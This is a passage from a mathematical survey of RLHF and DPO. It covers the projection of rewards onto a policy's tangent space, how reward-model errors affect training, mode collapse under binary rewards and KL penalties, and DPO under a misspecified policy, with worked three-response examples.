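A small change $\Delta$ to the parameters changes the log-probability of a response by about $s(x,y)\cdot\Delta$, and so changes its implicit reward by beta times that amount. For all pairs at once, the implicit reward is approximately

$$\bar r = \beta A^\top \Delta .$$

Vectors of this form, each a weighted sum of the parameters' effects on log-probability, make up the tangent space at the base policy. For the policy with length as its only feature, the tangent space is a line, and every reward on it is a multiple of the difference between a response's length and the average length for the prompt.

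Null directions are perpendicular to the tangent space under the inner product $\langle u,v\rangle_D = u^\top D v = \mathbb{E}_0[uv]$, which averages the product of two reward vectors under the base policy. The inner product of a tangent vector $A^\top v$ with a reward change $\delta$ is $v^\top A D\delta$. This is zero for every $v$ exactly when $AD\delta=0$, which is the definition of a null direction. Every reward vector can therefore be written uniquely as the sum of a tangent vector and a null direction.

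The dimensions of the tangent space and the null space add up to $m$. For an unrestricted policy, the tangent space has $m-q$ dimensions, where $q$ is the number of prompts, and the $q$ prompt-only shifts span the null space. For a policy with $d$ parameters, the tangent space has at most $d$ dimensions, so the null space has at least $m-d$. In a language model, $d$ is much smaller than $m$, so nearly all dimensions are null, but a useful reward can still lie largely in the tangent space.

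### The local optimum of RLHF

To find where RLHF takes the policy, we need the KL penalty as well as the expected reward. Write $\ell$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$. Because both policies' probabilities sum to 1, the KL divergence is the average of $e^\ell\ell-e^\ell+1$ under the base policy, and for small $\ell$ this is about $\ell^2/2$. Since $\ell\approx s\cdot\Delta$, the average over prompts is

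$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)\approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_0\big[s\,s^\top\big]=ADA^\top .$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ converts a change in the parameters into a change in the policy. Although the KL divergence is generally asymmetric, exchanging the two policies gives the same quadratic expression at this order.

Gopalan and colleagues combine the linear approximation to the expected reward with the quadratic approximation to the penalty:

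$$J(\theta)\approx \mathbb{E}_0[r]+\Delta^\top ADr-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\Delta .$$

The optimal $\Delta$ is of order $1/\beta$, so the terms in $\Delta$ that remain are of order $1/\beta$ and the omitted ones of order $1/\beta^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\beta F\Delta=ADr$, and hence

$$\theta^*=\theta_0+\frac1\beta\,F^{\dagger}ADr .$$

Here $F^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $F$, which equals the inverse when $F$ has one. $F$ has no inverse when some change to the parameters leaves every response's log-probability unchanged to first order, as when one parameter adds the same number to every logit. The equation then has many solutions, all of which give the same policy to first order, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one that changes the parameters least. A solution always exists, because $ADr$ lies in the range of $F$.

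For an unrestricted policy, the formula agrees with the exact optimum $\pi_0e^{r/\beta}/Z$. For large $\beta$, this optimum multiplies each base probability by about $1+(r-\bar r_x)/\beta$, where $\bar r_x$ is the average reward for the prompt. The same approximation holds for a restricted policy, but with only the tangent part of the reward.

The step from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$ is a natural gradient step of size $1/\beta$. Kakade introduced this kind of step into reinforcement learning in *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001) because the ordinary gradient depends on the units of the parameters. If we write $\theta=10\phi$ and train $\phi$, the gradient becomes ten times larger and each unit of $\phi$ moves the policy ten times as far, so an ordinary gradient step moves the policy a hundred times as far. Multiplying by the inverse of $F$ cancels both factors and gives the direction in which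 reward rises fastest for a given KL divergence, whatever the coordinates. In a simple control problem, Kakade's method reached a given level of performance about a thousand times sooner than the ordinary gradient. The formula matters even if developers don't use natural gradients, because it locates the optimum of the RLHF objective regardless of how training gets there.

The formula also covers objectives that are not ordinary rewards, such as a preference for varied behaviour. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a local update with a KL penalty depends only on the first derivative of the objective at the current policy. That derivative acts as a reward vector, so its null part has no effect on the update either.

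### Rewards with the same local optimum

The reward enters the local optimum only through $ADr$. Gopalan and colleagues group rewards accordingly. The equivalence class of a parameter vector $\theta$ consists of all rewards that have it as a local optimum:

$$\mathcal{R}^{\beta}_{\mathrm{eq}}(\theta)=\{\,r : ADr=\beta F(\theta-\theta_0)\,\}.$$

By their Lemma 6, if $r_1$ belongs to the class of $\theta$, then $r_2$ also belongs exactly when $r_1-r_2$ is a null direction. If both belong, then $ADr_1$ and $ADr_2$ both equal $\beta F(\theta-\theta_0)$, and subtracting gives $AD(r_1-r_2)=0$. Conversely, if $AD(r_1-r_2)=0$, then $ADr_2=ADr_1=\beta F(\theta-\theta_0)$, so $r_2$ belongs as well.

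Each class is thus a flat set parallel to the space of null directions. Proposition 7 gives the smallest member of each class, where the size of a reward is $\|r\|_D=\sqrt{r^\top Dr}$, the square root of its mean square under the base policy. For the class of $\theta$, the smallest member is $\bar r=\beta A^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$, the linearised implicit reward of the policy with parameters $\theta$.

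Gopalan and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but Pythagoras' theorem gives a shorter proof that also works when $F$ has no inverse. The vector $\bar r$ belongs to the class, because $AD\bar r=\beta ADA^\top(\theta-\theta_0)=\beta F(\theta-\theta_0)$. By Lemma 6, any other member is $\bar r+\delta$ for some null direction $\delta$. Since $\bar r$ is a tangent vector, it is perpendicular to $\delta$, and

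$$\|\bar r+\delta\|_D^2=\|\bar r\|_D^2+\|\delta\|_D^2 ,$$

which is larger than $\|\bar r\|_D^2$ unless $\delta$ is zero.

Now start from a reward $r$ and insert its local optimum into the formula for $\bar r$. Beta cancels, leaving

$$\bar r=A^\top F^\dagger AD\,r = Pr .$$

The matrix $P$ projects a reward $r$ orthogonally onto the tangent space, which removes the null part of $r$. The result, $Pr$, is the tangent vector closest to $r$ in mean squared error under the base policy. Beta controls how far the policy moves in response to $Pr$ but does not affect $Pr$ itself.

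Linear regression of the reward on the score functions gives the closest tangent vector. The fraction of the reward's within-prompt variance that the regression explains measures how much of the reward the policy can act on locally. In the accuracy example, length explains 4% of the variance. To leading order, RLHF raises the expected reward by $\|Pr\|_D^2/\beta$, and the KL penalty offsets half of this increase. The increase is never negative and is zero only if the whole reward is null.

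This regression has been part of reinforcement learning since 1999, when Sutton, McAllester and colleagues used it in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* to replace the noisy rewards an agent collects with the output of a learned function, without biasing the policy gradient. They proved that the replacement is exact under two conditions. The function must be compatible with the policy, which for a linear function means that its features are the score functions, and its weights must minimise the squared error. The remaining error is then perpendicular to the score functions, so it does not affect the gradient. They also noted that adding any function of the state does not change the gradient, though it can change the variance of estimates. For a language model that treats a whole response as one action, the state is the prompt, so this is the invariance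 to prompt-only shifts.

Kakade proved that the optimal weights in the regression are the natural gradient. In RLHF these weights are $F^\dagger ADr=\beta(\theta^*-\theta_0)$, which is $\beta$ times the change in parameters from the base model to the local optimum.

The part of the reward that the regression misses has a counterpart in recent theory. Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, study a variant of PPO, the algorithm commonly used for the second stage of RLHF. They prove that their variant converges to the optimum if the policy is unrestricted, but only up to the error of compatible function approximation if the policy is parameterised. Their measure of distance between policies differs from the KL divergence, so this error is not exactly the null part of the reward, but it has the same source. The null part adds to the gap between a restricted policy's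 local optimum and what an unrestricted policy could achieve, but it does not stop the restricted policy from reaching that local optimum.

The same matrix also matters for inferring a reward from behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) estimates the weights of a linear reward from an expert's demonstrations. It measures the error with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, because the loss's curvature shows which combinations of weights the demonstrations can identify. In a one-step problem, this Hessian is beta times the Fisher matrix. Weight combinations that don't affect the policy have zero curvature, so demonstrations cannot identify them.

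### The three-response example

For example, the policy with logits $(\theta,-\theta,0)$ has a uniform base policy at $\theta=0$. The scores of the three outputs there are 1, −1 and 0, so $A$ is the single row $(1,-1,0)$, and every diagonal entry of $D$ is 1/3. The tangent space is the line spanned by $(1,-1,0)$, and the null directions are the vectors whose first two entries are equal.

For the reward $(1,2,0)$, the gradient and the Fisher matrix are

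$$ADr=\frac{1-2}{3}=-\frac13,\qquad F=\frac{1+1}{3}=\frac23,$$

so $\beta\theta^*=-\tfrac12$. The reward splits into

$$(1,2,0)=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right)+\left(\tfrac32,\tfrac32,0\right).$$

The tangent part, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, makes the second response more probable and the first less probable. With a beta of 10, the probabilities become about 0.317, 0.350 and 0.333, and the exact optimum is at $\theta=-0.0526$, close to the local value of −0.05.

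The null part, $(\tfrac32,\tfrac32,0)$, is the sum of a prompt-only shift, $(1,1,1)$, and the vector $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-1)$. The shift does not affect preferences, but the second vector alone would lead people to prefer either of the first two responses to the third 82% of the time. That vector cannot move the policy, because raising the probability of one of the first two responses lowers that of the other. A reward of 100 for the third response and 0 for the others would not move the policy either. The tangent part has variance 1/6, a quarter of the reward's total of 2/3.

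The split depends on the base probabilities. Suppose the parameter and the reward stay the same, but the base policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. The vector $(\tfrac32,\tfrac32,0)$ is then no longer null. Under this reward vector, moving probability away from the third response increases the expected reward, and raising $\theta$ does this because the first response is six times as common as the second. This vector contributes about 0.85 to $\beta\theta^*$, while $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ still contributes −0.5, for a total of about 0.35. So the local optimum of RLHF, with the correct reward, makes the best response less probable than it was under the base policy. The expected reward still rises, because the first response gains probability mainly from the third, which has zero reward.

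### Errors in the reward model

In practice, the second stage of RLHF uses a learned reward $r+e$ in place of the true reward $r$. Because the local optimum is linear in the reward, the error moves the linearised implicit reward by $Pe$ and has no other effect to first order. The null part of the error is harmless. Judged by the true reward, the objective at the resulting policy falls short of its best local value by

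$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\|Pe\|_D^2 .$$

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it ranks two responses correctly. This count includes errors that have no effect on the policy, so it can rank reward models in the wrong order. In the three-response example with a uniform base policy and the true reward $(1,2,0)$, four reward models compare as follows.

| Learned reward | Wrong rankings out of three | $\beta\theta^*$ |
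|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 0 | −1/2 |
| (2.5, 3.5, 0) | 0 | −1/2 |
| (−2, −1, 0) | 2 | −1/2 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | +1/2 |

The reward $(-2,-1,0)$ ranks the worst response first and gets two of the three comparisons wrong, but the policy still moves exactly as it should because the error, $(-3,-3,0)$, is null. The reward $(2,1,0)$ gets only one comparison wrong, but its error, $(1,-1,0)$, lies entirely in the tangent space. This reward moves the policy in the wrong direction and lowers the expected true reward by about $1/(6\beta)$.

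The matrix $D$ also gives little weight to reward errors on rare responses. If the base policy produces a response once in a million attempts, an error in that response's reward has a weight of one millionth in the gradient. This holds only while the policy stays near the base, since training on the wrong reward can make rare responses common.

Null errors are also specific to one base model and one set of prompts. The error $(-3,-3,0)$ is harmless with the uniform base policy, but with base probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 it changes $\beta\theta^*$ from 0.35 to −1.35. A reward model that works well with one language model may therefore fail with another, even if its scores for every response stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for changes of environment: two rewards that are equivalent in the environment where the data come from can have arbitrarily different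 expected values for any action whose consequences differ in the new environment.

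## What RLHF does when the policy moves far from the base model

Near the base policy, RLHF projects the reward onto a flat tangent space. With a smaller beta, the policy moves further from the base, the realisable set curves away from that space, and the response frequencies that weight the projection change. At any distance, the best policy is still exactly the expressible policy with the smallest KL divergence to the unrestricted optimum.

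### RLHF as a projection

The unrestricted optimum $\pi_r$ is the base policy tilted by $e^{r/\beta}$. By the identity from the background section, the RLHF objective for a single prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. Averaging over prompts, we get for any set $\Pi$ of policies

$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

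The proof does not require $\Pi$ to contain $\pi_r$. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves the statement for parameterised policies, and Proposition 2.1 of *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* extends it to arbitrary sets. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats $\pi_0$ as a prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence and $\pi_r$ as the posterior, so that RLHF is approximate inference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley note that the posterior may lie outside the distributions a parameterised model can represent.

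If the class contains the base policy, the best policy $\pi^*$ in it scores at least as well as the base policy, which pays no penalty. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

With the correct reward, then, the optimum of RLHF never has a lower expected reward than the base policy, however restricted the class.

This guarantee is weak for everything except the average reward. The divergence averages over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often gives responses that $\pi_r$ makes rare, but fairly small when the policy omits responses that $\pi_r$ makes common. Suppose $\pi_r$ splits its probability almost evenly between two answers and gives a third a probability of one in a million. A policy that always gives the first answer has a divergence of 0.69, while one that splits evenly between the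 first and third has a divergence of about 6.6.

### The condition at an optimum

Let $s_\theta(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the score function at the current policy rather than at the base. The objective is the average of $r-\hat r_\theta$ over the policy's responses, where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. Its gradient has one term from the change in the probabilities and one from the change in $\hat r_\theta$:

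$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(r-\hat r_\theta)\,s_\theta\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[s_\theta].$$

The second term vanishes because score functions average to zero under their own policy. At any optimum, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(r-\hat r_\theta)\,s_\theta\big]=0.$$

The gap between the reward and the policy's implicit reward is uncorrelated with every score function at that policy, which makes the gap a null direction there. For an unrestricted policy, the only null directions are shifts that depend on the prompt alone, so the gap is such a shift and the formula for $\pi_r$ follows. At the base policy, the implicit reward is zero and the gradient is $ADr$, as before.

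The condition also holds at minima and saddle points, so a policy that satisfies it is not necessarily the best one. It does not give an explicit formula for the optimum either, because the implicit reward, the score functions and the response frequencies all depend on $\theta$.

### Null directions change as the policy moves

A log-linear policy has a flat realisable set, but its null directions still change as the policy moves, because the inner product weights each response by its current probability. In the earlier example with logits $(\theta,-\theta,0)$ and a uniform base, the difference between the true reward $(1,2,0)$ and the faulty reward $(-2,-1,0)$ is null at the base policy, so both rewards have the same local optimum, $\theta=-0.5/\beta$.

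At a beta of 1, the exact optima are far apart. The true reward gives $\theta\approx-1.00$ and a 66% probability of the best response, while the faulty reward gives $\theta\approx-0.33$ and 45%. Up to an additive constant, the error in the faulty reward is a bonus of 3 for the third response. That response's probability, $1/(1+e^\theta+e^{-\theta})$, peaks at the base policy, $\theta=0$, so the bonus has zero gradient there. Once $\theta$ moves away from 0, the gradient is no longer zero and pushes $\theta$ back toward 0.

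Testing the reward model on responses from the base policy therefore cannot certify it for the whole of training, even if the test ignores null errors. This may be one reason why moving the policy in stages helps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schedules, one that periodically makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and one that keeps the original reference and lowers the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. If every round converges, both schedules have the same unrestricted optimum after each round, because $i$ successive tilts by $e^{r/\beta}$ equal one tilt by $e^{ir/\beta}$. Resetting the reference still worked better. The paper's explanation is that the penalty then keeps the policy close to the region, found in the previous round, where the reward model is good.

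### Curvature can create several optima

A curved realisable set adds another complication. Take the policy with logits $(\theta,\theta^2,0)$, the reward $(0,5,0)$ and a beta of 1. The optimality condition has three solutions:

| $\theta$ | Kind | Objective | Probabilities of the three responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.18 | maximum | 3.911 | 0.1%, 99.0%, 0.9% |
| 0.31 | minimum | 1.580 | 39.4%, 31.8%, 28.9% |
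| 2.75 | maximum | 3.910 | 0.8%, 99.1%, 0.05% |

The unrestricted optimum scores 3.915, so both maxima are nearly as good as any policy could be. Their implicit rewards are still very different, about $(-2.2, 4.7, 0)$ and $(2.7, 7.5, 0)$ up to a shift. Expected reward barely distinguishes the two maxima because their implicit rewards differ mostly on responses that neither policy gives often.

The slope at the base policy is negative, so gradient ascent in small steps from the base reaches the maximum at −2.18, which here is also the better one, by 0.0009. Raising the reward of the first response from 0 to 0.2 makes the maximum on the right better, but the slope at the base stays negative and gradient ascent still goes left. So a small change in the reward can move the best policy to a distant part of the realisable set without changing which maximum training reaches.

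This example also shows a limit of the tangent space at the base, since a reward that is mostly null there may still be almost fully achievable further away. At $\theta=0$ the policy cannot separate the second response from the third to first order, and the tangent part of the reward accounts for only a quarter of its variance. The rest, which favours the second response over the third, is null at the base. But this null part determines most of the outcome, because $\theta^2$ separates the two responses once $\theta$ is no longer small.

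### The error of the local formula

For this policy and reward, the local formula gives $\theta^*=-2.5/\beta$. At $\beta=20$ that is −0.125, while the exact optimum is −0.166. At $\beta=100$ the two values are −0.025 and −0.0266. The error is roughly $15.6/\beta^2$, so the relative error shrinks as $1/\beta$.

Proposition 8 of Gopalan and colleagues gives general bounds. It assumes that the score functions have norm at most $G$, that the second and third derivatives of the log-probabilities have norms at most $L$ and $Q$, and that no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. With $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$, the linearised implicit reward of any response is then off by at most

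$$\frac{\beta L}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2,$$

and the quadratic approximation to the objective by at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}(G^2+L)}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2+\frac{\beta M}{6}\,\|\Delta\|^3,$$

where $M$ combines $G^3$, $LG$ and $Q$. If $\|\Delta\|$ is of order $1/\beta$, the first error is of order $1/\beta$ and the second of order $1/\beta^2$. For any tolerance there is thus a beta above which both errors stay within it. The proposition gives no numerical value for that beta, which depends on constants that nobody knows for a large network.

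The step to "$\|\Delta\|$ is of order $1/\beta$" needs more than the listed bounds. Gopalan and colleagues infer it from the boundedness of the implicit rewards, but a small implicit reward guarantees a small parameter change only if no distant parameters give nearly the same policy. The curve with logits $(\theta^2-1,\theta^3-\theta,0)$ is a counterexample because it crosses itself, with $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-1$ giving the same policy. With the base at $\theta=1$, the reward $(-1,1,0)$ is null, and the local formula predicts no change in the policy. But the branch through $\theta=-1$ runs in the direction of this reward, so for every large $\beta$ the best parameter is close to $-1$. The proposition holds if we exclude such crossings and redundant parameters, or if we consider only optima near $\theta_0$.

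### How large beta is in practice

Only the ratio of reward to beta matters, so a beta of 20 with a reward of 5 is equivalent to a beta of 4 with a reward of 1. Gopalan and colleagues study the case where beta is much greater than 1, but that condition means little without the range of the rewards.

For correct-or-incorrect rewards that range is 1, and typical betas are far below it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value and uses a beta of 1 as a stress test. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *AGPO* (2026) tries 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and keeps 0, although single-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark varies only from 76.3% to 77.2%. At a beta of 0.04 the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, so no linear approximation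 describes the resulting target.

Some algorithms also rescale the reward. GRPO, a variant of PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt, usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If 1% of responses are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the difference in reward between correct and incorrect responses grows to about 10, so a nominal beta of 0.04 acts like 0.004. Two papers that report the same beta may therefore have quite different effective penalties.

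The KL divergence that a run reaches is a better guide than its beta to how far the policy has moved, since a run with a small beta may stop early or a controller may adjust the penalty. In one experiment on human preference data, *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) starts with a beta of 0.01 and then adjusts it to bring the KL divergence towards 0.1. If that divergence is measured over whole responses, the typical log-ratio would be about 0.45, for which the local approximation is a reasonable first guess.

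### Correct-or-incorrect rewards

Models are now commonly trained to reason with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Without a KL penalty, any policy that is always correct is optimal, whether it always gives the same correct answer or spreads its probability over all of them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every such policy is a stationary point, so the gradient does not move the policy towards more varied correct answers.

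The penalty breaks the tie. If the base policy answers correctly with probability $a$, the unrestricted optimum does so with probability

$$\mu=\frac{a\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-a+a\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

As beta falls, the success rate $\mu$ approaches 1 and the optimum approaches the filtered distribution, which is the base policy conditioned on correctness. The total variation distance between the optimum and the filtered distribution, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is exactly $1-\mu$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* recommends choosing $\mu$ directly, because the same beta gives different success rates for different models. A target of 90% needs a beta of 0.23 if the base succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. The local theory is accurate at large betas, where training achieves very little. A beta of 20, for example, would raise a 10% success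 rate only to 10.5%.

For a restricted policy the limit can be different. Conditioning the base policy on correctness gives a policy with a KL divergence of $-\log a$ from the base. Always giving one particular correct answer $y$ gives a larger divergence, $-\log\pi_0(y)$, but is much easier to express, since the model only has to memorise one sequence of tokens. Suppose $a=0.35$, $\pi_0(y)=1/27$ and $\beta=0.1$. The conditioned policy scores 0.90 and the single-answer policy 0.67. If the model cannot express the conditioned policy, the single-answer policy still scores higher than every policy that is correct less than 67% of the time, however varied its answers.

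### A small autoregressive experiment

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tests this on the earlier bigram example, in which a three-token sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model, with randomly drawn logits, is correct 35% of the time. With only 27 sequences, the experiment can compute every gradient exactly, so sampling noise plays no part. These are the policies that gradient ascent found:

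| Beta | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The base model conditioned on correctness has an entropy of about 2.0 and puts 49% of its probability on the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. At small betas, the trained policy has a total variation distance of 0.67 from this conditioned distribution, although there is a bigram policy within 0.37 of it. Across eight random base models at a beta of 0.02, the trained policies are correct 99.6% of the time on average. Their mean distance from the corresponding conditioned distributions is 0.70, compared with 0.36 for the closest bigram policies found.

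Misspecification explains only part of the collapse that the paper attributes to it. A bigram policy chooses the last token without seeing the first, so to be always correct it must fix the outer token for each middle token. It can then produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. Among always-correct bigram policies, the penalty is smallest for the one that produces the three sequences with the largest total base probability, in their base proportions. This policy is the exact optimum as beta goes to zero. Since 000, 111 and 222 hold 51% of the conditioned distribution, the best three hold at least as much, and the optimum lies within 0.49 of that distribution. The further collapse from three sequences to one lowers the objective, so gradient ascent must have stalled or reached an inferior optimum.

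A second result supports this reading. When the policy can use the previous two tokens, it can express the conditioned distribution exactly, yet gradient ascent from the base model still collapses at small betas. Starting from a solution found at a moderate beta greatly reduces the collapse. Lowering beta gradually may therefore recover some of the lost variety, but in the bigram case it cannot recover more than three sequences without allowing errors.

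### Is the target itself too narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the problem to $\pi_r$ itself. The ratio of two responses' probabilities under $\pi_r$ is their ratio under the base policy times $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the base policy's ratio by about 22,000. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a similar result for whole solution strategies. Once the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best.

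When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor is the same for both, so $\pi_r$ keeps their probability ratio from the base policy. If the base policy gives one correct answer a thousand times as often as another with the same reward, so does $\pi_r$ at every $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward of good but rare responses. To make a response $y$ as probable as a good reference response $z$, $r(y)$ must equal $r(z)+\beta\log(\pi_0(z)/\pi_0(y))$.

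The two accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. With binary rewards, the target preserves the base model's mix of correct answers, so if variety means keeping that mix, its loss comes from restricted policies and imperfect training. But even an unrestricted policy trained perfectly would lack variety if the term means giving rare correct answers a substantial share.

### Other divergences

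One response to collapse is to aim directly at $p_*$, the base policy conditioned on correctness. With this target, the divergence that RLHF minimises is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_*)$, which is infinite for every standard language model because such models give wrong answers positive probability. The forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi)$ is finite, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability of a correct answer approaches zero. But it penalises wrong answers only weakly, and the bigram policy that minimises it is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model.

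Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use alpha-divergences, a family that runs from the forward divergence at $\alpha=0$ to the reverse at $\alpha=1$. Up to scale, their method gives each response the reward

$$\left(\frac{p_*(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1,$$

capped at 10 to limit noise. A wrong answer earns −1. With $\alpha=0.5$, a correct answer earns 0 if the policy gives it the target probability and 9 if the policy gives it a hundredth of that. With $\alpha$ close to 1, all correct answers earn nearly the same, and the method approaches ordinary training without a penalty.

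Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and tested it on 200 others. GRPO without a penalty solved far more problems than the base model on the first attempt, but the base model solved more once each had 16 attempts. The new method with $\alpha=0.25$ solved the most problems within 256 attempts and still improved on the base model's first-attempt accuracy. With $\alpha=0.999$ it roughly matched GRPO on first attempts and usually kept more coverage. Raising beta to 0.1 in GRPO also preserved coverage but somewhat reduced first-attempt accuracy, so an ordinary KL penalty can help when it is strong enough. The evidence comes from one task and one base model. They also leave open whether the divergences help because they have different optima within the restricted class or because they guide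 training along a better path.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) keeps the expected reward but replaces the reverse KL penalty with divergences that penalise the policy for losing responses the base model gives. With a forward KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the unrestricted optimum is $\beta\pi_0(y\mid x)/(\eta_x-r(x,y))$, where $\eta_x$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For binary rewards, this also approaches $p_*$ as $\beta$ falls. An unrestricted policy would therefore approach the same distribution under either penalty, but a restricted policy that drops a correct answer incurs a much larger penalty under the forward KL.

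## What DPO does with a reward the policy cannot express

When a policy cannot express the reward behind people's preferences, the objective in the second stage of RLHF is to find the policy closest to the unrestricted optimum. DPO's objective is to find the policy whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices on the pairs in the data. If the reward is realisable, one policy meets both objectives. Otherwise the two methods can favour different policies, and DPO's result depends on which pairs people compared.

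### DPO as a projection

Suppose there are unlimited choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with true reward $r$. For a prompt $x$ and a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$, $q_\theta$ the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts, and $n$ the preference count:

$$p=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad q_\theta=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big).$$

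A fraction $p$ of the $n$ choices favour $y$, so the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum n\,\big[p\log q_\theta+(1-p)\log(1-q_\theta)\big],$$

with the sum over all prompts and pairs. For each pair,

$$-p\log q_\theta-(1-p)\log(1-q_\theta)=d(p\,\|\,q_\theta)+h(p),$$

where $d(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips and $h(p)$ is the entropy of the true one. The entropy does not depend on $\theta$. DPO therefore minimises $\sum n\,d(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$, and it returns the realisable reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by its count. This is Proposition 1 of Gopalan and colleagues. They call it a reverse KL projection, but the true distribution comes first, as in the forward divergence of the previous section. RLHF puts the policy first, and it compares distributions over responses rather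 than over choices.

Each term is zero only when $q_\theta=p$. If the reward is realisable, some $\theta$ makes every term zero, and the counts do not matter as long as the comparisons link all the responses to each prompt. If the reward is not realisable, some terms stay positive, and how well the policy fits each pair depends on the counts.

Gopalan and colleagues connect this to Halbert White's 1982 paper *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. White showed that when the true distribution lies outside the model, the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges, under regularity conditions, to the parameters that minimise the KL divergence from the truth to the model. In DPO, an observation is a prompt, a pair of responses and a choice between them. The frequency of each pair is the same under the truth and the model, so White's divergence reduces to the weighted sum above.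 More data make the estimate more precise but do not bring it closer to the true reward. The limit also depends on where the data lie, as in any regression with the wrong model. For example, a straight line fitted to $y=x^2$ has slope 1 if the points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and slope 3 if they are spread evenly from 1 to 2.

Misspecification can also arise with an unrestricted policy, if people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, note that DPO's optimum does not depend on how developers sample the pairs under Bradley-Terry preferences, but can depend on it otherwise. Take the three groups of raters from the background section, who together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B, DPO puts A's reward $\log 2$ above B's and C's halfway between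 them, giving the ranking A, C, B. If nearly all are between B and C, the ranking is B, A, C. From here on, preferences follow Bradley-Terry and only the policy is limited.

### A reward that DPO gets backwards

The policy with logits $(\theta,-\theta,0)$ and a uniform base cannot express the reward $(1,2,0)$. Write $u=\beta\theta$. Each pair of responses, taken alone, asks for a different $u$:

| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | Value of $u$ that fits |
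|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | $2u$ | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | $u$ | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | $-u$ | −2 |

Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2u)-\sigma(-1)\big]+n_{13}\big[\sigma(u)-\sigma(1)\big]+n_{23}\big[\sigma(u)-\sigma(-2)\big]=0.$$

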